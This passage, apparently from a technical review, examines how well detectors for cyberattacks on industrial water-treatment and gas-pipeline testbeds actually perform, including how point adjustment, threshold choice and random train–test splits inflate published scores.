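z(t) = Σ f(j) · s(t − d·j), summed over j = 0, …, J − 1

where s is the signal, f is the filter, J is its length and d is the spacing between the readings it uses. With J = 2, d = 1 and weights of 1 and −1, the filter subtracts the previous reading from the current one and so measures how fast the level is rising. In a real detector, training sets the weights. Three layers with filters of length 3 and spacings of 1, 2 and 4 together cover 15 readings.

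A convolutional network uses the same filter weights at every position, so it needs few weights and can process all positions at once, whereas an LSTM has to process the readings in order. But a convolutional network can't respond to events further back than its layers reach.

Slow attacks are particularly hard to detect from short stretches of data. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore also applied their networks to the signal's frequencies, which they calculated with a Fourier transform of successive overlapping segments. They argue that this makes slow manipulations easier to detect but short attacks harder.

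### Learned sensor graphs and transformers

An autoencoder or convolutional network can pick up relations between sensors, but only implicitly. Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network (GDN) learns an explicit map of them. It gives each sensor i a list of adjustable numbers v_i, called an embedding, and measures the similarity of two sensors as

e_ji = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. GDN links each sensor to the k most similar ones, with k set to 15 for SWaT. To forecast a sensor's next reading, it combines the recent readings of that sensor and its neighbours. An attention mechanism recalculates the weight of each neighbour for every window. The embeddings start out random and change during training together with the rest of the network, so the graph changes as well.

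GDN scores each sensor's error by subtracting that sensor's median error and dividing by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the errors. Extreme values distort these two measures less than they distort the mean and standard deviation. GDN then takes the largest score across all sensors, because an attack may affect only one, and smooths it over time. The threshold is the highest score on held-back normal data.

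On SWaT, GDN reached a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81. Deng and Hooi then removed parts to see what each contributed. When they linked every sensor to every other, F1 fell only to 0.78. When they kept the graph but gave all neighbours equal weight, F1 fell to 0.68. On this dataset, the attention weights mattered more than the choice of links.

In one attack on the WADI testbed, the attackers forged a flow meter's readings but kept them within the meter's normal range. The forged flow rose, so GDN forecast that the signal for the valve controlling that flow would rise too. When it did not, GDN gave the valve its highest score, although the valve signal had not been forged. The flow meter was among the valve's most heavily weighted neighbours in GDN's graph, so an operator could have used the graph to trace the problem to the meter.

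A graph learned from data alone can miss real connections. In SWaT, a pump in the sixth stage washes the membranes in the third, so a valve and a pressure sensor in the third stage change together with that pump and a flow meter in the sixth. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* reports that GDN found only some of these links. Its method adds two graphs that use the plant diagram to restrict links to sensors in the same stage or in neighbouring stages. It reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for GDN. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.88 for GDN, so the detector has at least three different scores on data called SWaT.

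A transformer uses attention to calculate how relevant each reading in a time window is to every other, then forms a weighted average for each reading. It can connect the opening of a valve directly to a change in water level several minutes later, whereas an LSTM has to carry the valve's opening forward in its running summary. However, the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the window's length.

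*Learning Graph Structures with Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2021) presents GTA, a transformer that also learns a sensor graph. Its designers object to GDN's rule of linking each sensor to its k nearest neighbours. One drawback of that rule is that a sensor related to only two others is still linked to 15. In the comparison that gave GDN 0.73, GTA reached 0.78. TranAD, which uses two transformers to reconstruct the input, averaged only 0.50, and its scores varied widely from run to run.

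### The first results on SWaT

In 2017, Goh, Adepu, Tan and Lee trained stacked LSTMs on SWaT's first stage and applied cumulative sums to the forecast errors, as AICrit later did. Inoue and colleagues report that this method caught nine of the ten attacks on that stage, with four false alarms. They extended the approach to the whole plant, using an LSTM that estimates how probable each new set of readings is, given the readings before it, and flags the improbable ones.

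| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | about two weeks |
| One-class SVM | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 30 minutes |

The LSTM's F1 was slightly higher before rounding, a small gain for two weeks of computing. The score is also a poor guide to how many attacks it caught. The LSTM missed 23 of the 36 completely, including all five in which the attackers forged LIT-101, but its recall still reached 0.68 because it caught most of the ten-hour attack that dominates the test data. It usually detected readings that an attacker had fixed at an abnormal value, but missed gradual changes and wrong movements of valves and pumps. Three of the LIT-101 attacks fit this pattern. One was a slow rise, and in the other two the attackers held the level at 700 mm, an ordinary value for that tank.

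*Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018), a study supported by the security company Kaspersky Lab, reports how long its network took to detect each attack. When attackers pushed the reported level of the third stage's tank above its upper alarm mark, the network raised an alarm after 42 seconds. When they lowered the same reading by 1 mm a second, it took 297 seconds, by which time the reading was almost 300 mm off. This network and Inoue's LSTM and SVM all missed a similar attack on LIT-101, in which the reading rose by 1 mm a second. A forecast based on the last reported level is poorly suited to catching such a slow drift.

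Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 convolutional detector caught 31 of the 36 attacks. In their tests it beat the more complex recurrent networks while being much smaller and faster to train. They counted an attack as detected if an alarm overlapped with it or with a fixed period afterwards, since the plant often stays disturbed after an attack ends. That is reasonable for an operator, who wants to know about the disturbance either way. But Inoue and colleagues counted only alarms within the labelled attack periods, so the 13 attacks their LSTM caught are not directly comparable with the 31.

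### Language models as detectors

All these detectors need someone to choose a window, a threshold and many other settings. Lenz and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, hoped that a large language model would not need these settings. They gave it SWaT's readings and relied on it to identify what was abnormal. The full process exceeded their machine's memory. On every sub-process except the fifth, the model raised alarms almost constantly. The researchers also could not find out why it had raised a particular alarm.

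The amount of data is a likely reason for the memory problem. Ten minutes of SWaT contain 51 × 600 = 30,600 numbers, and a language model usually splits each number with several digits into smaller pieces. Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing detectors that give readings to a language model as text, and both reached an F1 of only about 0.6 on SWaT. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to language models' limited input length and to the detectors not modeling how sensors depend on one another.

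Their own system, ISTGPT, reached 0.95. It uses the language model GPT-4o only to prepare the detector. GPT-4o lists the sensors and actuators from the plant's manuals, diagrams and sample data, and proposes which of them influence which. Further prompts check and correct the proposed links. A much smaller graph network and an LSTM autoencoder then train on normal data and do the detecting.

The graph's quality matters, since F1 fell to 0.73 when the team replaced GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5. The 0.95 calls for some caution because attacks make up about 30 percent of the team's SWaT test data, compared with 12 percent in the complete file, which makes high precision easier to reach. The team also chose the threshold with the highest F1, and finding that threshold requires labelled attacks.

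Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, keep the language model in the running detector but rarely use it to make the decision. Their program takes SWaT data in 30-second windows and calculates features such as slopes, variances and how often a valve switches. Hand-written rules then check for four patterns: a forged rise in level, a valve forced to switch rapidly, frozen sensors and a slow drift. The program queries the language model only if no rule applies, and the model must answer in a fixed format. A filter rejects physically impossible answers, and a vote over several successive windows decides whether to raise the alarm.

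This detector caught all four attacks in a stretch of 1,400 rows, with no false alarms. A simple statistical detector caught one of them and wrongly flagged 273 windows. But each of the four attacks matched one of the four rules, which the researchers had tuned to SWaT. The results were also the same with two language models, and Kampourakis and colleagues say the language model is not the main detector. In a longer run of 10,000 rows, the system raised alarms in two short stretches totalling 19 rows. The researchers judged both to be real abnormal behaviour, but they had declared SWaT's own labelled attacks out of scope, so the run is weak evidence of how many of those the system would catch.

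The trials differ mainly in how much the language model has to do. In Aachen it had to judge raw readings from dozens of sensors by itself. In ISTGPT it maps the plant in advance, and in the system of Kampourakis and colleagues it handles the cases that the rules leave open. The choice of model may matter too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kampourakis and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. None of these papers reports a test with the strongest models of 2026, which might judge raw readings more accurately.

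## Do the published scores on water-treatment data hold up?

Several neural detectors have F1 scores above 0.8 on SWaT, and ISTGPT reached 0.95. But a weak detector can look strong because of what researchers count as catching an attack, where they set the threshold or which other methods they compare it with.

Readers can hardly check these decisions paper by paper. In *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues (2023) counted 130 new detection approaches in 2021 alone, and their published data come from 609 publications. Wolsing concludes from this survey that the usual evaluations do not fully capture what a detector can and cannot do, and that few researchers consider how a plant would choose and install one.

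### Point adjustment

Many papers calculate F1 only after point adjustment, a step that became common after a 2018 paper on monitoring web applications. If the detector flags even one sample in an attack, point adjustment counts every sample in that attack as caught. It leaves false alarms on normal samples unchanged, so it can raise F1 but never lower it.

The idea has a practical basis. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that an operator who receives one alarm during an incident can investigate and find the rest. Ordinary F1 gives a low score to a detector that raises one prompt alarm and then stops, although that alarm may be all the operator needs.

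A detector can easily flag part of a long attack by chance. Suppose a recording has 10,000 samples, 1,200 of them from a single attack, and a detector flags 1 percent of all samples at random. On average, it flags 12 attack samples and 88 normal ones.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 12 | 1,200 |
| False negatives | 1,188 | 0 |
| False positives | 88 | 88 |
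| Precision | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A detector that flags a random share p of the samples misses an attack of L samples with probability (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.01, it detects a 10-sample attack about 10 percent of the time and a 100-sample attack 63 percent of the time. It misses a 1,200-sample attack about six times in a million. Attacks in SWaT last from 100 seconds to almost ten hours, so random alarms score very well on it after adjustment.

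*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed this on real data by comparing the scores of seven neural detectors with those of three untrained baselines. The first baseline outputs random numbers, the second uses the size of the scaled sensor readings as its score, and the third is a network with random weights. The table shows F1 for these baselines and three of the neural detectors.

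| | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| USAD (paired autoencoders) | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| OmniAnomaly (recurrent autoencoder) | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| GDN (sensor graph) | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.570 |

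Random numbers score higher than all seven neural detectors on both datasets when the scores are adjusted. Without adjustment, the random numbers' F1 on SWaT falls to 0.216, the same as flagging every sample in a recording where 12 percent of the samples are attacks.

Even without adjustment, the untrained network's F1 of 0.789 on SWaT is higher than that of five of the seven trained detectors. An untrained network outputs values near zero whatever its input, so its residual is roughly as large as the readings. It therefore gives high anomaly scores to attacks that push readings to extremes, and SWaT has many of those. GDN did best, beating both the untrained network and the raw readings on four of the five datasets, but its lead on SWaT was small.

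Adjustment can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares an LSTM autoencoder on SWaT before and after training. Training raises the adjusted F1 score slightly, from 0.903 to 0.920, but lowers the unadjusted score from 0.756 to 0.454.

### Replacements and their own faults

Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise called PA%K, which adjusts an attack only if the detector flagged more than K percent of it. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment and K = 100 gives no adjustment. In the example above, K = 20 would leave the random detector's F1 at 0.02. But a random detector that flagged 25 percent of all samples would exceed that threshold, and its F1 would be 0.52 despite 2,200 false positives. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest calculating F1 for every K and taking the area under the resulting curve.

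Another option is to count an attack as caught only if an alarm comes within its first k samples, as *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) does. Random alarms are then less likely to count as detections, but k is hard to choose for SWaT, where some attacks take minutes to affect the readings. The benchmark also includes a version that counts each attack once, whatever its length. This would stop SWaT's ten-hour attack from dominating the result, but it would also give a brief disturbance the same weight as a ten-hour one.

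*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. This score combines precision counted over samples with recall counted over attacks. The random detector in the example has a precision of 0.12 and catches the only attack, so its composite score is 0.21 instead of 0.96.

Other measures avoid a fixed threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC, or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the area under the precision–recall curve, guessing gives roughly the share of attacks in the data. Volume under the surface (VUS) has a version for each curve and averages the area over buffers of different widths around each attack, so that a slightly early or late alarm still counts. Affiliation scores instead are higher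 when alarms are close in time to an attack.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could score well on these measures. Lyu counted how often a random detector reached 90 percent of the best score among six real detectors on 250 recordings from a public archive.

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
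| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 60% |
| VUS, precision–recall version | 2% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 7% |

The right-hand column matters because researchers often train a network several times and report the best run. A single random attempt has a median affiliation score of 0.68, and a few retries can raise it to the level of a real detector. The precision–recall version of VUS is harder to inflate this way because random alarms cannot have much higher precision than the share of attacks in the data. Lyu recommends precision–recall measures and asks researchers to state how many runs they made. The study did not cover SWaT or WADI, and on one benchmark with a high share of anomalies, even the precision–recall version of VUS failed to guard against retries in a quarter of the recordings.

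*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer raises VUS partly by chance, and corrects for this with

adjusted score = (V − V_random) / (V_max − V_random)

where V is the detector's score, V_random the expected score of a random detector and V_max the score of a perfect one. If random alarms score 0.60 on average, a detector with 0.80 has covered only half the distance to perfection.

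### A threshold that stopped working

A better measure does not solve the problem of choosing a threshold. Kim and colleagues used the threshold that gave each method its best F1, and finding that threshold requires labelled attacks. A plant operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, usually from normal data.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined what happens then, using stored residuals from five detectors on each of three datasets (SWaT, WADI and HAI), for 15 combinations. Four of the detectors are neural. GDN and FuSAGNet learn sensor graphs, TranAD uses transformers, and NSIBF combines a neural model of the plant with a Bayesian filter, which updates an estimate of the plant's state as new readings arrive. The fifth, GeCo, learns readable formulas instead.

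To compare them, Shi and colleagues calculated one common score from the residuals:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment, μ is their average on normal training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each residual varies and which ones vary together. For a single sensor whose residual has standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to ½ ((r − μ)/σ)². A residual 10 mm above average scores 50 if σ is 1 mm, but 0.5 if σ is 10 mm. Shi and colleagues call μ and Σ together the normal reference.

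They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data, so about 1 percent of those scores exceed it. If the plant had stayed the same, the false-positive rate in the test would also have been about 1 percent. On SWaT, only GeCo had a rate close to that. The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate, both in percent. A trailing threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in a recent 12-hour window, and the last column shows the results when the normal reference is updated as well.

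| Detector on SWaT | AUC, fixed reference | Fixed threshold | Trailing threshold | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 93.3 / 79.6 | 16.4 / 10.4 | 35.1 / 1.3 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 94.6 / 79.2 | 19.5 / 2.0 | 71.2 / 1.4 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 93.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 7.1 / 2.1 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 94.1 / 80.3 | 71.1 / 3.3 | 40.2 / 4.7 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 68.8 / 1.3 | 16.2 / 0.7 | 5.2 / 1.2 |

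With the fixed threshold, the four neural detectors flagged 78 to 80 percent of normal test samples. Their recall above 90 percent is weak evidence that they can distinguish attacks from normal operation, since a detector that flags nearly everything also flags nearly every attack. If attacks make up 12 percent of the samples, only about 14 percent of the samples GDN flags are attacks, compared with about 88 percent for GeCo.

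The change in SWaT's normal readings between the seven training days and the four test days probably contributes to this result, although Shi and colleagues do not identify a physical cause. The result also depends on their common score. Deng and Hooi used a different score and threshold for GDN and got a precision of 0.99 on SWaT. The 79.6 percent therefore applies only to GDN's residuals with Shi and colleagues' score and threshold.

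The choice of normal test data can hide such a failure. *PhaseNet++* (2026) avoids point adjustment and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of validation scores, which is sound practice. But its SWaT test combines 546 attack windows with 2,080 held-out normal windows. If those normal windows come from the same seven days as the training data, the test omits the change that caused most of the false alarms above.

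### Updating what counts as normal

One remedy is to update the reference as the plant changes. Shi and colleagues recalculated μ and Σ every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. As a safeguard, they paused updates for up to 24 hours when more than 20 percent of the previous hour's samples exceeded a recent threshold.

Updating had mixed results. On WADI, it raised GDN's AUC by 0.335, FuSAGNet's by 0.316 and TranAD's by 0.204. On SWaT, it raised FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.848 to 0.920 but cut GeCo's from 0.887 to 0.518, which is close to chance. On HAI, all five detectors got slightly worse.

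Much of the damage on SWaT comes from the ten-hour attack, which fills most of a 12-hour window, so an updating detector can learn it as normal behaviour. The safeguard helped FuSAGNet, whose AUC had been only 0.709 with unguarded updates, but did not help TranAD or GeCo. An operator therefore has to choose between a fixed reference, which goes out of date, and an updated one, which may include data from an attack in progress.

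Shi and colleagues tried to predict when updating would help, without using labels. They divided each recording into one-hour blocks, took the median of the blocks' median scores, and compared it with the value expected in normal operation. They recommended updating if the ratio was above 10 and keeping the old reference if it was below 3. Updating improved four of the seven combinations for which they recommended it, and the other three lost at most 0.037. All eight combinations for which they recommended keeping the old reference got worse when updated.

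The mean AUC was 0.751 without any updates and 0.759 when every combination was updated. Updating only the combinations the check marked raised it to 0.809. But the check used the complete recording, which a live detector does not have. It also transferred poorly to a batch-distillation plant, where only 5 of the 17 recordings marked for an update improved and 8 got worse.

### Why good ranking is not enough

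GDN and NSIBF had AUCs above 0.8 on SWaT while flagging about 80 percent of normal samples. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose normal samples score between 0 and 1 during training, and the designers set the threshold at 1. Later the plant changes, so that normal samples score 5 to 6 and attacks 7 to 8. Every attack still scores higher than every normal sample, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0, but the detector flags every sample. A threshold of 6.5 would separate the two groups, but the operator can't know that without first seeing how the changed plant behaves.

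If the threshold is the only problem, changing it can be enough. With a trailing threshold, NSIBF's false-positive rate fell from 80.3 to 3.3 percent, and the model still flagged 71.1 percent of attack samples. GDN needed a new reference in addition to a new threshold.

A score with a higher AUC can also produce more false alarms. Shi and colleagues applied two scores to the same GDN residuals from HAI and set both thresholds to target a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Their own score had an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.842 for a score modelled on GDN's own rule. Their score flagged 72.1 percent of attack samples, but its false-positive rate was 2.19 percent, more than four times the target. The GDN-style score had a false-positive rate of 0.51 percent but flagged only 38.4 percent of attack samples. HAI's test data contain over 39,000 normal samples and only 935 attack samples, so more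 than half of the samples flagged by Shi and colleagues' score were false alarms.

An overall AUC can also hide poor detection of individual attacks. GDN's overall AUC on HAI was 0.89, but its AUC for single attacks ranged from 0.25 to almost 1.00. An AUC of 0.25 means that GDN usually gave the attack lower anomaly scores than normal operation.

A better model of normal operation does not guarantee better detection either. When Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to GDN, its prediction error on normal HAI data fell by 27.3 percent. Average precision, a summary of the precision–recall curve, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for the new model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old one. Designers who judge a network by its prediction error could therefore make the detector worse without noticing.

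### Four simple checks

If an untrained network can match trained ones, much simpler detectors may be enough. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, reviewed 70 detectors trained on normal data and found that 63 percent used neural networks. They then built four detectors that each check one signal at a time:

- MinMax raises an alarm when a reading leaves its usual range.
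- Gradient raises an alarm when a reading changes too fast.
- Steadytime checks whether a signal keeps the same value for an unusually long or short time.
- Histogram counts how often each value occurs in a time window and compares the counts with those from training.

MinMax, Gradient, Steadytime and Histogram each learn a minimum and a maximum from normal data, then extend the range by half its width at each end. Steadytime and Histogram apply only to signals with at most ten different values, such as valve positions. If a tank's level stayed between 500 and 800 mm during training, MinMax allows 350 to 950 mm. It catches a forged reading of 1,100 mm but not one of 700 mm, though Gradient may catch a sudden jump to 700 mm.

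The table shows results on SWaT's 36 attacks. Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that predicts the next readings, and PASAD uses linear algebra to look for repeating patterns in each sensor's readings. Wolsing and colleagues ran both themselves.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 23 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Gradient | 25 | 64 | 0.01 |
| Steadytime | 14 | 4 | 0.81 |
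| Histogram | 13 | 0 | 0.78 |
| All four together | 27 | 23 | 0.78 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 26 | 37 | 0.17 |
| PASAD | 16 | 14 | 0.45 |

Steadytime has the best F1 in the table but detects only 14 of the 36 attacks. Gradient detects 25, but its F1 is almost zero because it raises an alarm only when a reading jumps. Point adjustment was meant to solve this problem, but counting detected attacks and false alarms separately solves it without rewarding random guesses.

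Twelve more complex detectors from earlier papers caught between 13 and 32 attacks each, with an average of 25, so the four simple checks did slightly better than the average but not as well as the best. The simple checks also help locate the attack. For 21 attacks, Gradient's alarm came from the sensor or actuator that the attackers had targeted. But the combined detector was in alarm for 19,621 seconds outside the labelled attacks, or about five and a half hours over four days.

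Wolsing and colleagues helped their detectors by excluding seven of the 51 signals because they no longer followed the patterns seen in training. An operator could not know this in advance. They also designed the checks after studying typical attacks in such datasets.

Results on other data are therefore more informative. The four checks together detected 86 percent of attacks on HAI, 64 percent on WADI and 22 percent on WDT, another water testbed. WDT also includes attacks such as network scanning that do not affect the process, and the complex detectors did no better there. Seq2SeqNN caught only 4 percent on HAI, but this is weak evidence about neural networks in general, since all four networks in Shi and colleagues' study ranked HAI's attack samples well, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.91.

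These checks could miss novel attacks because they ignore relations between sensors. None of the four would detect a forged level reading that stays in its usual range and changes at a plausible speed but contradicts the flow meters.

### Learning relations without a neural network

Principal component analysis (PCA) does take relations into account. It finds the directions in which normal readings vary most and rebuilds each new set of readings from those directions alone:

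x̂ = μ + V Vᵀ (x − μ)

where x is the list of readings, μ its average on normal data, and the columns of V are the chosen directions. The difference between x and x̂ is the residual. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree, at anything from 0 to 4 litres a minute. PCA needs one direction, along which both rise and fall together. If an attacker forges one meter so that they show 3 and 1, PCA rebuilds both as 2 and leaves residuals of +1 and −1. MinMax would raise no alarm, since both values are in the normal range.

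PCA trains quickly and has few settings, but its scores on SWaT vary widely between studies, probably because researchers prepare the data differently. A weak PCA baseline can make a new network look better than it is, so researchers should prepare the data for PCA as carefully as they do for the network.

GeCo is closer to the way an engineer would describe a plant. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, wanted to avoid both the opaque alarms of machine learning and the detailed plant knowledge that expert systems require. GeCo searches historical process data for state-space models, which calculate the next state of the plant from its current state and inputs. For the first tank in SWaT, such a model could take the form

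h(t+1) = h(t) + a·q_in(t) − b·q_out(t)

where h is the water level, q_in and q_out are the flows, and the data determine a and b. This is the tank equation in discrete steps, and an engineer can check whether the fitted numbers make sense. The comparison in *GeCos Replacing Experts* found that GeCo performed better than existing detectors and as well as rules derived by experts. The project also included a user study, according to Wolsing, because whether a model is comprehensible depends on the people who have to read it.

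Another team, Shi and colleagues, compared GeCo, which uses readable formulas, with other detectors. On SWaT, GeCo had the highest AUC with the fixed reference and was the only detector whose threshold held. On WADI, its AUC was only 0.675, and its average precision was 0.099, barely above the 0.067 expected from guessing.

### The case for neural networks, and for combinations

Neural networks can represent relations that PCA can only approximate. For instance, the flow through a valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure difference across it, and the effect of opening the valve depends on whether a pump is running. A linear model fitted to ordinary conditions will be wrong at the extremes, where an alarm matters most. Neural networks also need no hand-written rules, which is an advantage over expert systems but not over GeCo and the four simple checks, since those learn from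 data too.

Some neural detectors still outperform the alternatives under stricter scoring. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, GDN had an F1 of 0.57 on WADI without point adjustment, compared with 0.35 for the best untrained baseline. In Shi and colleagues' study, NSIBF had an AUC of 0.886 on WADI, far higher than GeCo's, and three of the four neural detectors ranked attacks better than GeCo on HAI.

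Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, report a still larger advantage. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four counts into account:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The score is 1 for perfect detection and around 0 for guessing. On a reduced version of SWaT, iTransformer, a transformer that compares whole sensor histories with one another, scored 0.964. Using the size of the raw readings to detect attacks scored 0.000.

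This is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.781 that Kim and colleagues obtained from raw readings. Part of the difference may come from the threshold. Kim and colleagues used labels to choose the best one, while Boggia and colleagues describe an automatic method based on extreme values, which can set a poor threshold even when the anomaly scores rank the data well. Boggia and colleagues also chose iTransformer's settings, and the rule for combining sensors, by the highest MCC. They do not state whether they used point adjustment. The 0.964 shows that iTransformer can do well with favourable settings, but not that an operator could have found those settings without labelled attacks.

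Different detectors miss different attacks, so combining them may work better than choosing one. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows that on SWaT, the supervised detector STAND gave low scores during normal operation but also scored near zero during an attack in which one signal dropped sharply. A check on how fast that signal changes might have caught the attack. Wolsing and colleagues compared twelve complex detectors, which together caught 35 of the 36 attacks, while the best single one caught 32.

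The rule for combining alarms also affects both false positives and missed attacks. Suppose five detectors each independently flag 1 percent of normal samples by mistake. If any one detector can raise the alarm, the false-positive rate rises to 4.9 percent. If at least three must agree, it falls to about 0.001 percent, but an attack that only one or two detectors flag goes unreported. Wolsing used ensemble learning, which fits the combining rule to data, and found that it improved detection while reducing false positives.

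Voting works best when detectors make different mistakes, but detectors trained on the same recording often make the same ones. With Shi and colleagues' fixed threshold, the four neural detectors each flagged about 80 percent of normal SWaT samples. If they voted on the same samples, at least 58 percent of normal samples would get at least three of the four votes. Adding GeCo as a fifth voter would not clear those samples, because three votes is still a majority of five.

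## The gas-pipeline experiment: withholding attacks from training

A direct way to test a detector on novel attacks is to leave one type of attack out of the training data and see whether the detector still finds it. SWaT is poorly suited to this because, as *SoK* notes, each of its attacks occurs only once. Researchers at Mississippi State University recorded many repetitions of each attack on a miniature gas pipeline, and in 2022 Kus and colleagues used that recording to test three supervised detectors.

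### One pipe, 35 attacks

*A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research* (Turnipseed, 2015) describes the laboratory pipeline. A pump raises the pressure in the pipe, a relief valve releases it and a sensor measures it. A controller keeps the pressure at a set point by switching the pump or opening the valve. A master unit reads the pressure and sends new settings to the controller over Modbus. Turnipseed put a computer between the master unit and the controller to record every packet, alter some and add others. A script simulated the operator by changing the settings at random.

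*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) reports 274,628 packets, of which 60,048 (about 22 percent) belong to attacks. The 35 attack types fall into seven categories. One category is the misuse of function codes, the numbers in Modbus packets that tell a device what to do, such as read or write.

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
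| Naïve response injection | 4 | Reporting a random or negative pressure |
| Complex response injection | 7 | Reporting a false but plausible trend in pressure |
| State commands | 5 | Switching the pump or the valve |
| Parameter commands | 12 | Changing the set point |
| Function codes | 3 | Forcing the controller to listen only |
| Denial of service | 1 | Sending packets with wrong checksums |
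| Reconnaissance | 3 | Scanning for other devices |

Turnipseed made this dataset to replace a flawed earlier one, in which the set point was always 20 psi unless an attacker had changed it. A detector could therefore treat any other value as proof of an attack. A simple neural network classified 100 percent of the old data correctly but only 85 percent of the new. The university's download page, *ics data sets*, carries a warning about the older data, and *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) sets them aside in favour of the newer version. *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) still uses the older version, from 2014. As with SWaT and WADI, scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

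The dataset matters because much research depends on it. *SoK* found that 11.8 percent of 609 publications used it, more than any other public dataset. SWaT was second at 9.0 percent.

### What a random split hides

Researchers usually shuffle the packets, train the detector on 80 percent of them and test it on the rest. The test packets are therefore new examples of attack types that were already in the training data. The 35 types average 1,716 packets each, or about 1,370 for training and 340 for testing. Even for a type with only 10 packets, the chance that all of them land in the test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

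In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) list random splitting among the flaws that inflate published scores, and call for chronological splits. On the gas-pipeline data, such a split would keep most neighbouring packets together, but the test attacks would still not be novel, because Turnipseed's program repeated the attacks in random order.

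The three detectors that Kus and colleagues tested were originally scored this way. *Machine Learning for Reliable Network Attack Detection in SCADA Systems* reports an F1 above 0.99 for a random forest and above 0.96 for a bidirectional LSTM. A random forest combines the votes of a set of decision trees, each of which sorts packets by a series of questions about their contents. The third detector is an SVM that separates normal packets from attacks instead of drawing a boundary around the normal ones.

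The bidirectional LSTM is the only neural network of the three. It processes a sequence forwards and backwards, so how it classifies one item can depend on later ones. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that this restricts such networks to offline analysis, unless they receive live traffic in chunks.

Even for known attacks, the scores depend on training with many attack examples. Wolsing and colleagues kept the normal training data constant and varied the number of attack packets. With all 48,049 attack packets in the training set, the random forest had a recall of 0.987. Recall fell to about 0.44 with 5,000 attack packets, which is still more than 140 per attack type on average. The SVM showed a similar trend.

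The number of examples needed varied greatly between attacks. The forest needed only about three packets to learn an attack that clears the controller's memory registers, probably because that attack uses a function code absent from normal traffic. For another attack, recall kept rising in proportion to the number of examples. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that the forest was memorising particular packets, because learning a general rule should have made recall level off early.

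### All attacks but one

Kus and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five equal parts and training each detector five times, with a different part as the test set each time. In their first experiment, they also moved every packet of one attack type from the training data to the test set. Repeating this for all 35 types took 5 × 35 = 175 training runs per detector. They then did the same with whole categories of attacks.

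Leaving a category out barely affected how well the detectors found the other categories, but it often ruined their recall on the missing one. These are the clearest cases:

| Missing category | Detector | Recall after training on it | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State commands | LSTM | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Parameter commands | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Function codes | LSTM | about 100% | 99.9% |
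| Function codes | Random forest | about 100% | 100% |

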